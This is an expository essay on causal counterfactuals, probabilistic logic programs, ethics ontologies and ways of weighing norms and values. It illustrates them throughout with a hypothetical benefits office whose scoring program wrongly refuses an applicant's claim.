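Pearl arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the upper two levels with aspirin. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about doing, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question about imagining. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that sales data alone can't show what happens if a shop doubles its price, because customers may behave differently once the price changes.

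Questions at the top level are counterfactual: they ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. As *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) stresses, the answer has to keep the error terms of the case that actually occurred. Pearl's procedure has three steps. Take Ewa, who had an incomplete record and scored 34:

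1. Abduction: work out the error term from what happened. Since 34 = 30 + U, Ewa's U is 4.
2. Action: intervene by replacing the equation for R with R := 1.
3. Prediction: recompute with the same U. Ewa would have scored 30 + 25 + 4 = 59, and the office would have paid.

Another applicant, Ivo, scored 22, and suppose that Mara's record was incomplete too.

| Applicant | Actual score | U | Score with a complete record | Decision with a complete record |
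|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa | 34 | 4 | 59 | Award |
| Ivo | 22 | −8 | 47 | Refusal |
| Mara | 41 | 11 | 66 | Award |

The link "an incomplete record causes a refusal" fits all three applicants. It also meets the requirement that a cause always produces its effect, because an incomplete record always leaves the score at 45 or less. A program with only this link gives Ewa and Ivo the same explanation, although a complete record would have secured the benefit for Ewa but not for Ivo.

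The numbers assume that completing the record changes nothing else in the file, because setting R to 1 leaves U unchanged. A real employment record might show wages that scorer-4 counts against the applicant, and Ewa's true result could then be lower than 59. A modeller who expects this should add wages as a separate variable.

### What data about other applicants cannot settle

The office generally can't recover the right equation from past decisions, however many it has. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observations do not determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

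Experiments don't always close the gap either. Suppose every value of U is equally likely, whether or not the record is complete, and compare the equation above with a rival:

S := 30 + 25R + (1 − 2R)U

The rival equation gives the same scores as before when a record is incomplete, but it reverses the sign of U when the record is complete. This could happen if scorer-4 treated savings as reassuring in an incomplete file and suspicious in a complete one. Because each value of U is as likely as its negative, both equations predict the same spread of scores among applicants with complete records, and the same spread among the rest. They also predict the same results for any trial in which the office completes records at random. It would refuse about 32% of the applicants whose records it completed, since 10 of the 31 values of U leave the score under 50. But under the rival equation, Mara would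 have scored 44 with a complete record and been refused, while Ivo would have scored 63 and received an award.

Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, describes how an educational programme could have an average effect of zero because it helps some pupils and harms others. Without strong assumptions, researchers usually can't calculate the exact share of pupils it helped, but they can often put bounds on it. In Maringgele's hypothetical case, the share lies between 12% and 23%.

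Decisions made by software are often simpler to check. The office can read scorer-4's code, or run Mara's file again with the record marked complete and everything else unchanged. It can't repeat a human caseworker's decision this way. So after an automated refusal, keeping the exact version of the program and the file it received may help an applicant more than a large collection of other people's results.

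### A refusal with a fault behind it

Suppose again that the fault at 10:42 sent the refusals before any program had compared scores with the minimum. Let F be 1 if the fault occurs, and let the office send a refusal if S is under 50 or F is 1. Mara would still have received the letter if she had scored 60, because of the fault, and she would have received it without the fault, because her score was 41. If something is a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, then neither the score nor the fault caused the letter.

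Joseph Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by defining an actual cause relative to a model and a context. In Halpern's later version of the definition, a modeller may hold other variables at the values they actually had while changing the suspected cause. To use it here, we need a variable C for ordinary refusals, which are based on the score. Let C be 1 if the mailing program compares the score with the minimum and refuses because the score is too low, which it does only when S is under 50 and there is no fault. The office then sends a refusal if C or F is 1.

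On 3 March, F was 1 and C was 0. If we hold C at 0 and remove the fault, there is no letter, so the fault is a cause. Raising the score makes no difference whichever variables we hold fixed, so the score is not a cause. Most people would conclude the same from the story. But this result required a modeller who knew to include C, and a log showing that the fault came first. With only S, F and L in the model, the score and the fault have the same role, and the definition can't distinguish them.

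### Rules that allow interventions

Equations are awkward for an office that keeps its knowledge as general rules about applicants, policies and decisions. Logic programming offers a way to combine the two. ProbLog is a language in which a program consists of rules and of facts that hold with a given probability. The scoring example, reduced to yes-or-no statements, looks like this:

```
0.4::u1.    0.32::u2.
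incomplete :- u1.
weak_file :- u2.
refused :- incomplete.
refused :- weak_file.
score_under_25 :- incomplete, weak_file.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". A file is weak if U is −6 or lower, which has a probability of about 0.32. The 0.4 for incomplete records is invented. Kiesel and colleagues read the rules for each statement as one equation, so "refused" is true exactly when "incomplete" or "weak_file" is. To intervene on a statement, a program deletes every rule that has the statement on its left, then adds the statement as a fact if it is to be true. Completing everybody's record therefore means deleting the rule for "incomplete".

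For counterfactuals, Kiesel and colleagues make two copies of the rules that share the same random facts. They add the evidence about what happened to one copy and apply the intervention to the other. In their example, a sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, when the probability of rain is 0.1. The evidence is that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery. If the sprinkler had been off, the road would have been slippery with probability 0.1, because the sprinkler being on means that it is spring or summer. A single copy can't give this answer, because once the sprinkler is switched off in that copy, the evidence that it was on has zero probability.

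In the office's program, the answer depends on how much evidence a clerk enters. If the clerk enters only that the record was incomplete and the office refused the claim, the probability that it would have refused the claim with a complete record is 0.32 for both Ewa and Ivo. If the clerk adds that Ivo scored under 25 and Ewa did not, the probability becomes 1 for Ivo and 0 for Ewa. A program made of rules can therefore answer the question, but it needs the score, which a causal link alone does not include.

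Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, object that using two copies makes a program larger and requires untestable assumptions about independence between the two worlds. Their method rewrites a single program, replacing the changed statement with a fixed value wherever other rules use it. On randomly generated programs, it took about 65% as long as the two-copy method.

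The published procedure fails on the scoring example, though, because it checks the evidence inside the altered program, while the accompanying proof keeps evidence and intervention in separate copies. Once records are complete, nobody can score under 25, so the evidence about Ivo has zero probability and the procedure can't calculate an answer. For Ewa, the evidence that she did not score under 25 becomes true of everybody, and the procedure returns at best 0.32 instead of 0. The procedure works for questions whose evidence the intervention can't affect, such as an applicant's age. Ivo's question compares a score he got with a decision he didn't get, so answering it requires some assumption connecting the two situations.

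Rules that form loops need extra care. Suppose arrears lead to a refusal, and a refusal leads to arrears. A program could "explain" each by the other, with nothing to start either. *Logic Programming Semantics for Causal Processes* (Weitkämper, 2026) reports an argument for the stable model semantics, a standard way to interpret logic programs. The argument is that this semantics accepts only explanations that begin outside the rules.

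Loops that run through a "not" can produce wrong predictions even under standard semantics. In an example from Rückschloß and Weitkämper, Anna and Kilian each answer the doorbell if they hear it and the other doesn't answer. Anna answers with probability 5/12. Adding rules that one of two children then eats a bar of chocolate if Anna answers raises her probability to 1/2, because the standard calculation shares probability equally among the possible outcomes, and Anna now answers in two of them instead of one. If one child decides in advance not to eat any chocolate, her probability falls back to 5/12. These changes are wrong because what the children would do afterwards shouldn't affect whether Anna answers. Rückschloß and Weitkämper avoid this by calculating probabilities in causal order, and they prove that the standard calculation for ProbLog is already sound when no loop contains a "not".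 An office's rules will often meet that condition, but they should be checked.

### Recording where a causal graph came from

All these methods need someone to supply a model. *The SoCK Ontology (Synthesis of Causal Knowledge)*, by Ehrenmüller and Kook (2025), offers a vocabulary for recording where that model came from. SoCK describes a causal graph by its nodes, its edges and the method that produced it, which may be a statistical algorithm, a language model or a human expert. It can also record the data the method used and the assumptions the method needs, such as that the data include every common cause of the variables. It can record how far two graphs differ as well.

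SoCK can also represent some kinds of ignorance. An edge normally links a cause node to an effect node, but a separate relation covers cases where the data don't determine the direction. Because each edge belongs to a particular graph, the office could store both an expert's graph and an algorithm's without choosing between them.

SoCK has no terms for equations, interventions or counterfactuals. It could record that an algorithm found an edge from the employment record to the score, but a program couldn't compute Ewa's 59 or Ivo's 47 from that. SoCK has a class for directed acyclic graphs, but it states only in a comment for human readers that these graphs can't contain loops, so a reasoner would accept a member of the class that contains one. Ehrenmüller and Kook still label the specification a draft, and they last revised it in March 2026.

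### A test on an assembly line

*CausalTrace* (Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for factory operators that combines causal analysis with an ontology. The sensor data came from 285 cycles, run over 30 hours, of a laboratory line that repeatedly assembles and dismantles a toy-like prototype rocket. Some cycles had parts missing. Two algorithms each estimated a causal graph over eight variables, one with 20 edges and the other with 15. When a fault occurs, the system ranks possible root causes by the strength of the causal paths leading to the fault and by how far each sensor's readings fall outside a range set by experts.

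The ontology and a knowledge graph supply descriptions, units and tolerance ranges. The system also checks operators' edits to the causal graph against the ontology. A language model then answers questions in plain English, using a prompt that includes the estimated causal effects.

Shyalika and colleagues compared the full system with a ranking based on simple correlations and with a version of CausalTrace that had no ontology or knowledge graph. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The other four measures compare the system's root causes with those the experts named.

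| | ROUGE-1 | Jaccard overlap | Average precision, top 3 | Precision, top 2 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ranking | – | 0.33 | 44% | 51% | 0.50 |
| CausalTrace without ontology | 0.56 | – | – | – | – |
| Full CausalTrace | 0.91 | 0.92 | 94% | 97% | 0.92 |

The version without the ontology has a result only for ROUGE-1. The comparison therefore gives some evidence that the ontology brings answers closer to the experts' wording, as expected, since it supplies the official names and descriptions. It gives no evidence about whether the ontology helps to find the right cause. Shyalika and colleagues write that the version without the ontology sometimes produced invalid causal paths, but they don't report how often.

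The large gap between full CausalTrace and the correlation ranking is more impressive, but it doesn't isolate the causal graph's contribution either, because CausalTrace also used the experts' tolerance ranges and the correlation ranking, as described, did not. Six human evaluators gave the system's answers an average of 4.59 out of 5 for agreement with reference answers. This is a good score for a question-answering tool, but it doesn't show that the causal graph is correct.

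CausalTrace also has a check that its makers call counterfactual validation. For a link from A to B, it predicts how much B should change when A moves from a low value to a high one. It then compares this prediction with the average difference in B between records where A was low and records where A was high. The check uses only observed values of A, which in Pearl's terms is seeing rather than doing. A common cause of A and B could therefore make a false link pass or a true one fail. Applied to smokers and matches, the check could support the conclusion that carrying matches makes people smoke. To test a link properly, an operator would have to change A on the production line while leaving B's other causes alone, and then measure B.

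## How values and norms can be represented

A causal model can show that with a complete employment record Mara would have scored 66 and the office would have paid her. To show that the office should have waited for the record, somebody has to add statements about what the office must do and what it should care about. Four things are easy to confuse here.

| | Example | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
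| Norm | The office must ask for a missing record before it refuses a claim | Conduct either meets it or violates it |
| Value | Accuracy | Conduct serves it to a greater or lesser degree |
| Record that someone holds a value | The office manager ranks speed above accuracy | It is true if the manager does rank them this way |
| Claim that something is good | In benefit decisions, accuracy matters more than speed | Somebody has to argue for it, and the manager's opinion doesn't settle it |

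Confusing a record of what someone values with a claim about what is good is especially harmful in an ontology. The triple "speed, outweighs, accuracy" records the manager's ranking as a fact that every program reasons from. To record only that the manager holds this view, an author can create an individual, ranking-1, and link it to the manager, to speed as the higher value and to accuracy as the lower. A reasoner can't infer from ranking-1 that speed outweighs accuracy unless somebody adds an axiom that makes the manager's rankings binding, and Mara's lawyer could find that axiom and object to it.

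Ontologists represent economic value in a similar format. *Towards an Ontology of Value Ascription* (Andersson, Guarino and colleagues) treats the ascribed value as a quality of the person who ascribes it, because an object gains no new quality when somebody values it. The paper takes no position on which list of values is right. *The Common Ontology of Value and Risk* (Sales, Baião and colleagues, 2018) models each ascription as an individual entity with an assessor, a target and a magnitude, such as low, medium or high.

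The office could borrow this format, but Sales and colleagues designed it for use value (how well something serves a person's goals) and explicitly set ethical values aside. They also argue that use value is always relative to somebody's goals. If the office applied that view to ethics, "the refusal was unfair" could only mean that the refusal hindered somebody's goals, and claims about what is good would just describe what people want.

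Some work on software agents records values without judging them. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024), each agent has a value profile and acts to make the world more compatible with it. The profile helps explain what the agent does, whatever one thinks of those values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a framework should specify how values and norms are structured, instead of treating every stated preference as equally valid. In Mara's office, such a framework might rule out the manager's preference for speed if it came only from a bonus for closed files.

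### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose a model that keeps norms and values apart and then combines them. A norm takes a situation and an action and labels the pair forbidden, permitted or obligatory, or gives no label if it doesn't cover the case. Together the norms mark out an acceptable region, AR. A value is a function v that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In situation s, the program should choose

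a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

which is the action with the highest value among the acceptable ones. If there are no norms, every action is acceptable and the program simply maximises value. If there are no values, any acceptable action will do. When several values are in play, an aggregation function Γ first combines them into one number. A weighted sum is a common choice for Γ, but Sileno and Zurek don't commit to it, and they call the whole formalisation a sketch.

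The modeller has to decide how to treat actions that no norm mentions. Under a permissive default, everything that isn't forbidden is acceptable, while under a restrictive default, only actions that some norm permits or requires are acceptable. If the office wrote its rules before it bought scorer-4, they may not mention refusals that no clerk has read. Refusal-17 would then be acceptable under the permissive default and unacceptable under the restrictive one.

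The modeller also has to specify that an obligation to do one thing forbids the alternatives. Otherwise, if a norm makes it obligatory to ask for the missing record but no norm forbids refusing, refusing stays inside the acceptable region under the permissive default. Sileno and Zurek leave such choices to whoever supplies the detailed logic.

### Three options for Mara's claim

Suppose the office scores three ways of handling an incomplete claim from 0 to 10 for speed and for accuracy. All the numbers are invented.

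| Option | Speed | Accuracy | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse now | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Ask for the missing record | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Refer to a person | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.6 |

With equal weights, refusing scores highest, at 6.5. If a norm forbids refusing a claim with an incomplete record, the best remaining option is asking, at 6.0, which is half a point lower by the office's own scoring. With a weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on accuracy, the norm doesn't change the choice, because referring scores highest, at 7.6.

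Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on accuracy. Without the norm, referring scores highest if w is below 1/3, asking if w is between 1/3 and 4/9, and refusing if w is above 4/9. If a log shows only that the office asked for a record, the norm may have excluded a refusal that the weights favoured, or the weights may have favoured asking anyway, as they would at w = 0.4. The difference matters to later applicants, because repealing the norm would bring back refusals only in the first case. To make the decision traceable, the office has to keep the norms, the scores and the weights.

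A norm can also encode a value without stating it. Sileno and Zurek note that a modeller can replace an objective, with some loss, with a ban on actions that score below a threshold. For example, a ban on decisions with an accuracy below 5 would exclude refusing an incomplete claim now. But a clerk who reads only "do not refuse incomplete claims" can't tell that the rule's purpose was accuracy, or how much accuracy the office wanted.

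OWL can store the scores and weights, but an OWL reasoner won't multiply and add them, so a separate program has to calculate the totals. That program also has to treat the list of options as complete. "Asking is the best option" is a closed-world conclusion, because an option that nobody entered, such as paying Mara provisionally until her record arrives, might score higher than the three listed.

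### When every option is forbidden

Suppose the office may not refuse incomplete claims and must decide every claim within thirty days. Today is day thirty, so it can't wait for the record, and a budget rule forbids referring small claims to a person. The acceptable region is then empty, and the formula returns no action. Sileno and Zurek treat an empty region as the sign of an unresolved conflict between norms. This is arguably more useful than a program that picks the least bad violation without reporting it, since the office learns that nobody can follow all its rules at once.

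Mara still needs an answer, though, and Sileno and Zurek point out that inaction is also a decision. If somebody adds "leave the file alone" to the list of options and no norm forbids it, the region is no longer empty, and the program will choose that option.

Sileno and Zurek resolve conflicts between norms with a function that adds overriding rules for the situation. One such rule might set aside the deadline when the applicant can supply the record within two weeks. The choice of rule depends on how the office balances its values, so even an office that reasons only from norms needs a way to weigh those values when its norms conflict.

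It also matters whether the office writes the result down as a rule. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing, which settles only the case at hand, from definitional balancing, which also states the conditions under which the same solution applies to later cases. If the office used definitional balancing, Ewa, whose record was also incomplete, could cite the rule in her own appeal.

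Representing a norm doesn't ensure that the mailing program will follow it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates representing a norm from technically preventing its violation, because an agent that takes a norm into account may still break it to pursue another goal. In Sileno and Zurek's formula, a forbidden action can't be chosen however high it scores, but this protects Mara only if the mailing program uses the formula.

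### Where the weights come from

Sileno and Zurek attach an aggregation function to each role that an agent plays, such as caseworker or parent. A reader can see which role the function's weights belong to, but the model has no way to record who chose them or why.

Giving every value equal weight still involves a choice, because the result depends on how the modeller has divided up the values. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), for example, combines preferences by taking the plain average over all the values in a set. Suppose an ontologist splits accuracy into "no wrongful refusals" and "no wrongful payments", and each option keeps its old accuracy score on both. Speed now has a third of the weight instead of half. Refusing drops to 5.7, while asking and referring tie at 6.7, so the split changes what happens to Mara, though the ontologist may have made it to tidy the class hierarchy.

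The office could instead estimate the weights from past decisions. If clerks who were free to choose usually refused incomplete claims at once, a program could infer that w was above 4/9, but not its exact value. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) objects that a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that the recorded choice looks the same in each case. More data of the same kind won't distinguish these motives. The clerks may have refused claims to meet a monthly target they all thought was foolish. Even if they sincerely preferred speed, that is a fact about the clerks, and someone would still have to argue that the office should share their preference.

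Asking people directly has a related problem if the questions force a choice. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when people have to choose between options they cannot compare, their choices will look irrational in the data the system learns from, because they may choose differently on another day. A program that fits weights to such choices treats the differences as noise around a ranking that doesn't exist. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the system has to allow for incomplete preferences.

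Law offers a more open way of setting weights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that AI systems with several values also need meta-principles for trading them off, much as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge does. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* gives a formula for such trade-offs and challenges the neat division between norms and values. In Alexy's theory, rules are the only norms that conduct either meets or violates. Principles, such as freedom of expression, are also norms, but they require people to realise something to the greatest extent possible, so they behave like the objectives in Sileno and Zurek's model.

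Alexy's Weight Formula compares two colliding principles, i and j:

W(i, j) = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

I is how seriously a measure, or its omission, interferes with the principle. The single-subscript W is the principle's abstract weight, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. Interference can be light, moderate or serious, for which Alexy suggests the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Principle i takes precedence if the result is above 1, and principle j does if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate.

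Alexy applies this to a German case in which a satirical magazine had to pay damages to a paraplegic reserve officer. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the damages as a serious interference with freedom of expression (4), and the words "born murderer", in their humorous context, as at most a moderate interference with the officer's personality right (2). With the other factors equal, the result is 4/2 = 2, so freedom of expression took precedence. The magazine had also used a slur about the officer's disability, which the court considered a serious interference with his personality right. That gives 4/4 = 1, and the court upheld the damages for the slur.

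In Alexy's account, each number stands for a statement such as "this interference is serious", which somebody has to justify by argument. An ontology could store the statement and its justification. The office might create an individual, weighting-3, and link it to the two values, their weights, the kind of claim it covers, the official who set it, the date and the reasons. A program could then report that the refusal of Mara's claim rested on a weight of 0.5 for speed, which the manager set in January to clear a backlog. The report wouldn't show that 0.5 was a good choice, but Mara's lawyer would know which number to challenge and whom to ask about it.

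### Values without a common scale

Spizzirri's other objection, which comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is that no correct weights exist. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If he is right, better data won't help anyone find correct weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the main argument for such cases, which uses small improvements. Suppose an experienced caseworker judges that asking for the record is neither better nor worse than refusing now. The office then finds a way to ask one day sooner. Asking has improved, but the caseworker still doesn't consider it better than refusing. If the two options had been equally good, the extra day would have made asking better, so they weren't equally good. A weighted sum can't express this judgement, because two totals are either equal or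 one is larger.

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases. The caseworker may not know which option is better. "Better" may be vague, like "bald", so that there is no definite answer. Or, as Ruth Chang argues, the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. If an ontology leaves the comparison blank, a reader can't tell whether one of these explanations applies or someone forgot to fill it in.

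One alternative to a single scale is a partial ordering, in which some pairs of options have no ranking. Sileno and Zurek allow value assessments to take this form. In the simplest version, one option beats another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This rule can reject some options. For example, letting Mara's file sit for a month and then refusing might score 3 for speed and 4 for accuracy, and asking beats it on both. But the rule can't rank any two of the three original options, because each gain in accuracy comes with a loss of speed.

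So the program still has to pick one. Spizzirri lists the possibilities as an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or a human decision each time, and thinks the last doesn't scale. That objection seems too strong for benefits offices in general, since clerks can handle hard cases, and Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. In Mara's case, though, the ordering leaves every incomplete claim undecided. Sending all of those to a clerk is itself the third option, which scores 2 for speed, so deferring to human judgement isn't a neutral way to break the tie.

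The economist Amartya Sen offers a weaker standard, under which a choice is justified if no available option is better. All three options meet this standard. However, a series of justified choices can leave the chooser worse off. Suppose the office begins by asking for missing records (4, 8). A new manager switches to immediate refusals (9, 4), which are neither better nor worse than asking. The next manager returns to asking, but with a longer form that slows everything down (3, 8). This is neither better nor worse than refusing, so the second switch is also justified, but the office now has a worse version of its original procedure.

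The Encyclopedia describes several replies, including John Broome's view that such a switch is not irrational if the person disowns the earlier choice. If the office keeps its past options and scores, a program can at least detect the problem by comparing the new procedure with every earlier one, not just the current one.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, represent a legal rule as a preference between values that holds only under stated conditions and uses no numbers. In their example, health security outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures have failed. The values come from an ontology with four basic values (freedom, security, utility and equality) and eight more specific principles, such as fairness and efficiency. The ontology allows different orders of preference, and the rules supply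 the order for a given case. Benzmüller and colleagues encoded the theory in a proof assistant, a program for building and checking formal proofs, and used it to reconstruct well-known property cases about wild animals.

Mara's office could adopt the rule "if a record is missing and the applicant can supply it within two weeks, accuracy outweighs speed". Anyone can read and dispute its conditions, which is harder with a bare 0.8. But the rule doesn't specify how much speed an extra point of accuracy is worth. If the office takes it to mean "compare accuracy first", referring the case beats asking the applicant by 9 to 8 on accuracy, however long the queue for a caseworker gets. Conditional preferences work better for a lawsuit, where a court has to find for one side, than for a choice among several options that differ by degree.

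### IEEE 7007-2021

The best-known attempt to standardise this kind of vocabulary is IEEE 7007-2021, an ontology for robots and automated systems from the engineering association IEEE. In *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2023), Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, who worked on the standard, call it the first industry standard of its type. The standard has a small top-level ontology and four domains.

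| Domain | What it describes | A use in Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and Ethical Principles | Agents, their plans and actions, and the norms that constrain them | The rule about missing records, and the plan that scorer-4 carried out |
| Data Privacy and Protection | Personal data, who controls them, and consent | Who may read her employment record |
| Transparency and Accountability | Explanations, their audience and the data behind them | A letter explaining the refusal to her |
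| Ethical Violation Management | Violations of norms, and who is responsible for them | A finding that the refusal broke the rule, and who answers for it |

The domain on violations connects causes to norms. An authority has to give grounds for holding somebody responsible, which can include the event that caused the violation and the duties of their role. Under the axioms, an autonomous system acting alone can't be responsible for a violation, so an official can't close Mara's complaint by recording that scorer-4 was responsible.

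Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. One norm obliges the teams to send emergency services to high-risk areas, and another forbids evacuating people to unsafe areas. In the OWL version, if an evacuation's destination is unsafe, a rule marks the prohibition as "activated" and the evacuation as "disabled". This is a working example of the constraint half of Sileno and Zurek's model. The rule has the usual weakness of open-world reasoning. If nobody has recorded whether an area is safe, the rule doesn't apply and the evacuation stays enabled.

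The standard offers much less support for values. If two safe areas remain, one near and one well supplied, nothing in the example helps the robot choose between them. The standard has a class called Ethical Dilemma for cases in which norms conflict or no choice is clearly acceptable, so a system could classify Mara's day-thirty problem correctly. But Houghtaling and colleagues describe no scores, weights or order of preference that would resolve it.

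The standard therefore supports classification and, once somebody adds specific norms, the exclusion of forbidden actions, but it doesn't support weighing values against each other. This seems partly deliberate, since the standard doesn't prescribe particular norms or ethical theories, and IEEE (2021) suggests using it as a guideline or a reference "taxonomy" for people from different fields. An office that wanted to weigh speed against accuracy would have to add its own classes for values, scores and weightings.

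### The AI-Ethics Ontology

*An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (Pileggi, 2026) presents the AI-Ethics Ontology, written in OWL, which lets people search and compare published sets of AI principles. Version 1.0 covers two sets, Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. It has 19 classes, including Framework, Principle, Requirement and Fundamental Right, and 192 individuals. A user can ask which principles appear in both documents, or how each document describes a principle they share.

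The ontology supports only classification. It has ten object properties, which link one individual to another, but no data properties, which would link an individual to a number or a piece of text. An author therefore can't enter Mara's 9 for speed or a weight of 0.5 without extending the ontology. It also has no class for norms that a particular action could violate. An author could link refusal-17 to the principle of fairness as an "example", but a program couldn't determine from that link whether the refusal was an example of fairness or of unfairness.

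Pileggi prefers description to prescription and deliberately uses few axioms. The ontology's relations have ranges but no domains, so the triple "fairness, keyword, AI system" implies nothing about what kind of thing fairness is. The classes Principle and Requirement aren't disjoint. This is necessary because accountability is a principle in one document and a requirement in the other, and Pileggi links the two as equivalent.

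Pileggi also equates fairness in the Australian document with fairness in the European one, while warning that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies. If the ontology states that the two are the same individual, a reasoner applies everything stated about one to the other, and a user who asks what Australia's principle of fairness involves may get an answer drawn partly from the European document. Recording the two as separate but similar would lose some convenient inferences, but Mara's lawyer could still tell which document a demand came from. Pileggi tested the ontology with two standard reasoners and describes it as a research prototype that still needs validation in outside applications.

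## Inference patterns as explicit knowledge

Mara's record can now hold facts, causes, norms and values, but not the steps that lead from them to a decision. An author can add reasoning to a system as rules, which a reasoner executes to produce new conclusions, or as stored descriptions of how somebody reasons. People can search these descriptions and object to them, but the descriptions produce no conclusions by themselves.

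W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026), a draft rule language for graph data, describes how rules are executed. Each rule has a body, the pattern to look for, and a head, a template for new triples. A processor finds every match for the body, fills in the head, and repeats this until no new triples appear. The draft defines the output as a graph of new triples. A rule's author can give it an identifier, but the output may contain a triple such as "refusal-17, status, provisional" without showing which rule produced it.

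A stored description might consist of the triples "inference-3, uses pattern, deduction" and "inference-3, has conclusion, statement-8". These triples don't make any program deduce statement-8, and someone could enter them even if no program had ever made the inference. By contrast, Besnard and colleagues' program executes their patterns for causal explanation.

### Deduction and justifications

In a deduction, the premises entail the conclusion. Suppose the office's rules let applicants ask a clerk to review some refusals, and its ontology contains these four statements:

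| | Statement | Without it, the other three would allow that |
|---|---|---|
| a | Refusal-17 is a refusal | Refusal-17 is an award |
| b | Scorer-4 issued refusal-17 | A clerk issued it |
| c | Scorer-4 is a scoring program | "Scorer-4" is a clerk's user name |
| d | Every refusal that a scoring program issues is reviewable | The office reviews nothing |

Together, the four statements entail that refusal-17 is reviewable. In logical notation, statement d is ∀x∀y (Refusal(x) ∧ issuedBy(x, y) ∧ ScoringProgram(y) → Reviewable(x)). The four statements are a justification for the conclusion because it follows from them, but not if we remove any one. The right-hand column shows that each removal leaves a possible situation in which refusal-17 isn't reviewable. The record also includes the time of the refusal, but this isn't part of the justification because the conclusion follows without it.

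A conclusion can have several justifications. If the ontology also includes the statements that refusal-17 concerns housing benefit and that every decision about housing benefit is reviewable, they form a second justification. The office could then repeal statement d without affecting Mara's right to a review.

A justification shows that certain premises are enough for the conclusion, but the reasoner may have used other premises, so it isn't a log of what the reasoner did. This hardly matters for a deduction, since people can review refusal-17 whichever route the reasoner took, but it matters much more when somebody asks why an agent acted.

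### A conclusion that an exception overturns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes defeasible inference as drawing conclusions tentatively and being ready to retract them given more information. Such inferences are common in law. In Antoniou's example from German law, a foreigner who has committed a crime is usually expelled, but political refugees are an exception.

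Suppose the office normally refuses claims that score under 50, but not if the applicant is in emergency housing. This rule is hard to express as an ordinary axiom. The axiom "every claim under 50 is refusable" contradicts the exception. Adding "unless the applicant is in emergency housing" removes the contradiction, but then a reasoner that treats missing facts as unknown can't apply the axiom to Mara's claim until somebody records that she isn't in emergency housing.

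Default logic avoids both problems. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, give the form of a default as a : b / c. If a holds, and b is consistent with the known facts, then c holds. The office's default is:

scoresUnder50(x) : ¬inEmergencyHousing(x) / refusable(x)

On 3 March, Mara has scored 41 and her file contains nothing about emergency housing. It is consistent with the file that she isn't in any, so the program concludes that her claim is refusable. On 5 March a shelter reports that she has been staying there since February. The default no longer applies, and the program withdraws its conclusion, although nobody has deleted anything. (Default logicians call b a "justification", which has nothing to do with the minimal sets above.)

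Catala is a programming language for tax and benefits law, built on a version of default logic in which one default can take priority over another. Merigoux and colleagues designed it to match the way statutes are written. American tax law, for example, lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises this to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exclusion for anybody who used it in the previous two years. In Catala, each paragraph has its own piece of code, so a lawyer can compare the code with the law. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits when they translated the rules into Catala. The text that people inspect is also the program that runs, so the description and the execution are less likely to differ.

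The W3C draft can express defaults too. A rule can require that a pattern be absent, which the processor checks only after finishing all the rules that could produce that pattern. Rerunning the office's rules on 5 March would therefore not produce the conclusion that Mara's claim is refusable. However, the draft lets users decide whether to merge conclusions into the original data. If the office merged them on 3 March, "claim-17, status, refusable" would be an ordinary fact in its records, and the new run wouldn't remove it. To prevent this, the office has to keep conclusions apart from the original facts or store each conclusion with its premises.

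### From a goal and a value to an action

Practical reasoning ends in an action. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, start from Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which somebody wants a goal, an action would achieve it, and so they should perform the action. This isn't a deduction, because the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. There may be a better way to reach the goal, or the action may do more harm than the goal is worth.

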